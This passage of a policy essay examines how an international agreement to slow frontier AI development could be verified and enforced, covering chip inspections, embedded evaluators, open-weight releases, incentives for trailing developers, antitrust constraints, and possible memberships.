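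A follower that needs less compute is harder to catch this way. The 13,800 chips in Mistral's new data centre could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 12 weeks. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 28 megawatts, as much as 23,000 American homes. A developer needs only 1,380 chips to perform $10^{25}$ operations in the same time, and these would fit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Suppose inspectors randomly check a country's one million registered chips. They need about 170 checks for a 90% chance of finding a chip from an undeclared run of the larger size, and nearly 1,700 for one of the smaller size. They would find nothing if the developer used smuggled chips that were never registered.

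Some trailing developers are easier to inspect than the leaders. A start-up that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud company, and a government can require that company to identify its customers. Huawei's chips are harder to count because only the Chinese government could give inspectors a reliable figure, so an agreement can't rely on Nvidia's sales records alone.

Counting chips doesn't show what a company does with them, because it can use the same ones to serve customers or to develop its next model. A limit on the speed of AI development would have to distinguish these uses, and might need to be very strict. In the economist Gan's model of AI-driven research, a company that cuts the share of compute it uses to improve its models from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period by only four months, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Delaying it by a year requires cutting the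 share to about 8%. Under an 8% limit, a company that secretly kept its share at 50% would be using more than six times the compute allowed.

Embedded evaluators could detect that, since they would see which jobs a company ran and how closely it watched its agents. Anthropic has committed to admitting them. Beijing seems very unlikely to give American evaluators the same access to DeepSeek, but rival countries have accepted resident inspectors at sensitive sites before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left the plants and didn't need to see the designs. An AI evaluator would need to see much more, so each country might instead use its own evaluators under a common procedure, or accept some from a third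 country.

Open release makes one kind of verification easier, because any government can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test the same model that everyone else has. But inspectors can't count or supervise the copies. People can also train the model further with far less compute than Moonshot used to make it, and so stay under any compute threshold.

An agreement therefore has to apply before publication. It could require developers to share a model privately with other members' testers for some weeks before publishing its weights, a longer and compulsory version of what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It could also forbid publishing models above a certain level of hacking or biological capability. But if one developer outside the agreement publishes a strong model, everyone gets its capabilities, including developers that could never have trained it themselves.

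### What could bring followers in

The usual model for a bargain between leaders and followers is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) apply the same logic to technology races in general, arguing that a leader can make a race less dangerous by sharing knowledge with followers that agree to stop racing. In AI, the leader could guarantee followers access to the best models, or help them use those models in medicine and industry.

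Followers won't all value such an offer equally. Let access be worth $A$ to a follower, and let $v$ be the chance that the leader later withdraws it. If the follower keeps racing, it has a chance $q$ of winning a prize worth $W$ and spends $k$ on the attempt. It accepts when

$$(1-v)\,A \ge qW-k.$$

As a made-up example, say that access to the leader's AI is worth 4 to a follower that agrees not to race, winning the race is worth 20, and racing costs 1. A distant follower with a 10% chance of winning expects to gain 1 from racing, so it accepts the offer unless it thinks the leader is more than 75% likely to withdraw access. A close follower with a 30% chance expects to gain 5, so it would refuse the offer even if it were certain to keep its access. The bargain therefore suits Canada or India much better than it suits Moonshot, whose participation matters more.

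America's June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models has also made such an offer less credible. A promise of access would be more convincing if a treaty fixed the terms, or if members ran the shared models in their own data centres.

A further objection is that help given for peaceful purposes can be diverted. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, though India never joined the treaty. Peaceful uses are even harder to separate from the race in AI, because a company with access to a leader's model can distil it or use it as a research assistant. A leader could instead offer finished applications, such as a drug-discovery service, but these are worth less to a country that wants independence.

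Gan's model supports a more radical form of sharing, in which every company publishes its findings about capabilities as soon as it makes them. Nobody could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. But Gan points out that real open releases come late, leave some research private, and are also available to foreign rivals. The leaders would also have to give up the advantage that investors have paid for.

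The leading companies would give up much less by offering to share safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms this could take, including joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared compute for safety work, which would help smaller companies most. American companies would benefit if this made an accident in China less likely. But the offer gives other developers little incentive to sign, because the leaders have good reason to share safety methods with or without an agreement. Sharing can also speed up the race. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, companies respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

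Members could restrict market access by agreeing to buy AI services only from developers that follow the rules, as the EU already does to some extent. This would put pressure on a company that sells widely abroad, such as Alibaba, but less on one that earns most of its money at home. It also wouldn't stop a German bank from downloading an open-weight model. To prevent that, members would have to forbid their own companies from using such models, and those companies would pay more for alternatives.

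Members could also deny chips to outsiders. That threat is strongest against countries that can still buy them, such as France and the Emirates. The United States has already carried out most of that threat against China, so it would have to offer to relax controls instead. That offer may be less persuasive than the United States expects. China is allowed to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few of them while it builds its own industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If China turns down chips it's allowed to buy, it probably won't accept a limit on frontier AI to get more of them, unless the offer includes much better ones.

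### What competition law allows

The leaders might try to avoid these negotiations by making an agreement among themselves, but American competition law limits what they can agree to. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead identifies four ways cooperation on safety could violate it: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets or sharing commercially sensitive information. The legal risk can deter companies from cooperating even if a court would have allowed it.

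A joint slowdown restricts output, because customers get new models later, and a safety motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that a trade body can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is roughly what AI companies would need to argue.

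If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree only to slow themselves down, their customers lose but Meta and Mistral gain. If they also agree to deny model access to companies that don't adopt their safety rules, those companies lose business and can sue for three times the damage. Safety standards can also shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let a plastic conduit manufacturer's claim for damages stand. A standard that only the richest AI companies could afford to meet would attract the same suspicion if those companies had written it.

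The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, but notes that the commitments cover safety controls, not the speed of development. Nvidia is also a signatory, and if it agreed with the others to withhold chips from developers that hadn't signed, that would look like an illegal boycott. The US government, however, can restrict the same chips through export controls.

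American antitrust law already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm. Felstead suggests extending this approach to AI safety through new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. A limit on the speed of AI development would be legally safest if a statute or regulator imposed it, since companies would then be obeying the law instead of agreeing with their competitors.

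An American law wouldn't protect developers from antitrust action abroad. The EU can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for illegal agreements, and its guidelines favour standards that any competitor can help to write. China has an anti-monopoly law, which its regulator used against Nvidia in 2025. A pact that included trailing developers would be easier to defend in the US, the EU and China than one that kept them out, though a pact with many members can still be an illegal cartel.

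### Three possible memberships

An agreement among the American leaders would be the quickest to make, because one government could enforce it and the companies already accept outside testing. But Moonshot limits how long it could last. If Moonshot is three months behind and its progress doesn't depend on the leaders, it would catch up after six months if they slowed to half speed. Adding Meta, Amazon and xAI to the agreement would stop those companies from overtaking the leaders, but Moonshot would still catch up in six months.

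An agreement between the United States and China would remove that limit. It would cover almost every developer known to be within six months of the frontier, and the next developer after those might be a year or more behind. If the leaders slowed to half speed, a developer a year behind would need two years to catch up, and would probably need more American or Chinese chips to do it. The agreement would be difficult to reach and then to trust. China would have to supervise dozens of companies, some of which train on rented machines abroad, and the United States would have to accept inspections of its most valuable companies. A small secret advance would also be worth more once everyone else had slowed down.

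Other countries would have reason to dislike such a deal, because two governments would decide how fast the technology advanced and who could buy the chips. Those governments could, for example, set the limit just above what French or South Korean developers could build. Other countries would be more likely to cooperate if they had a say in the thresholds.

An agreement among all capable states would deal with those complaints and bring in the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply the chipmaking machines and chips that everyone needs. It would also take the longest to negotiate, and each new member could demand exceptions. The G20 could probably agree on incident reports and testing standards well before its members agreed to limit how fast AI is developed.

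An agreement could give different countries different duties. Every country with a serious developer could report incidents and test models before release, while limits on frontier training could apply first to the United States and China, then to other countries as their developers approached the frontier. Malaysia and Thailand have no developers near the frontier, but they would have to accept inspections from the start. Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and they could easily avoid a limit that didn't cover those sites.
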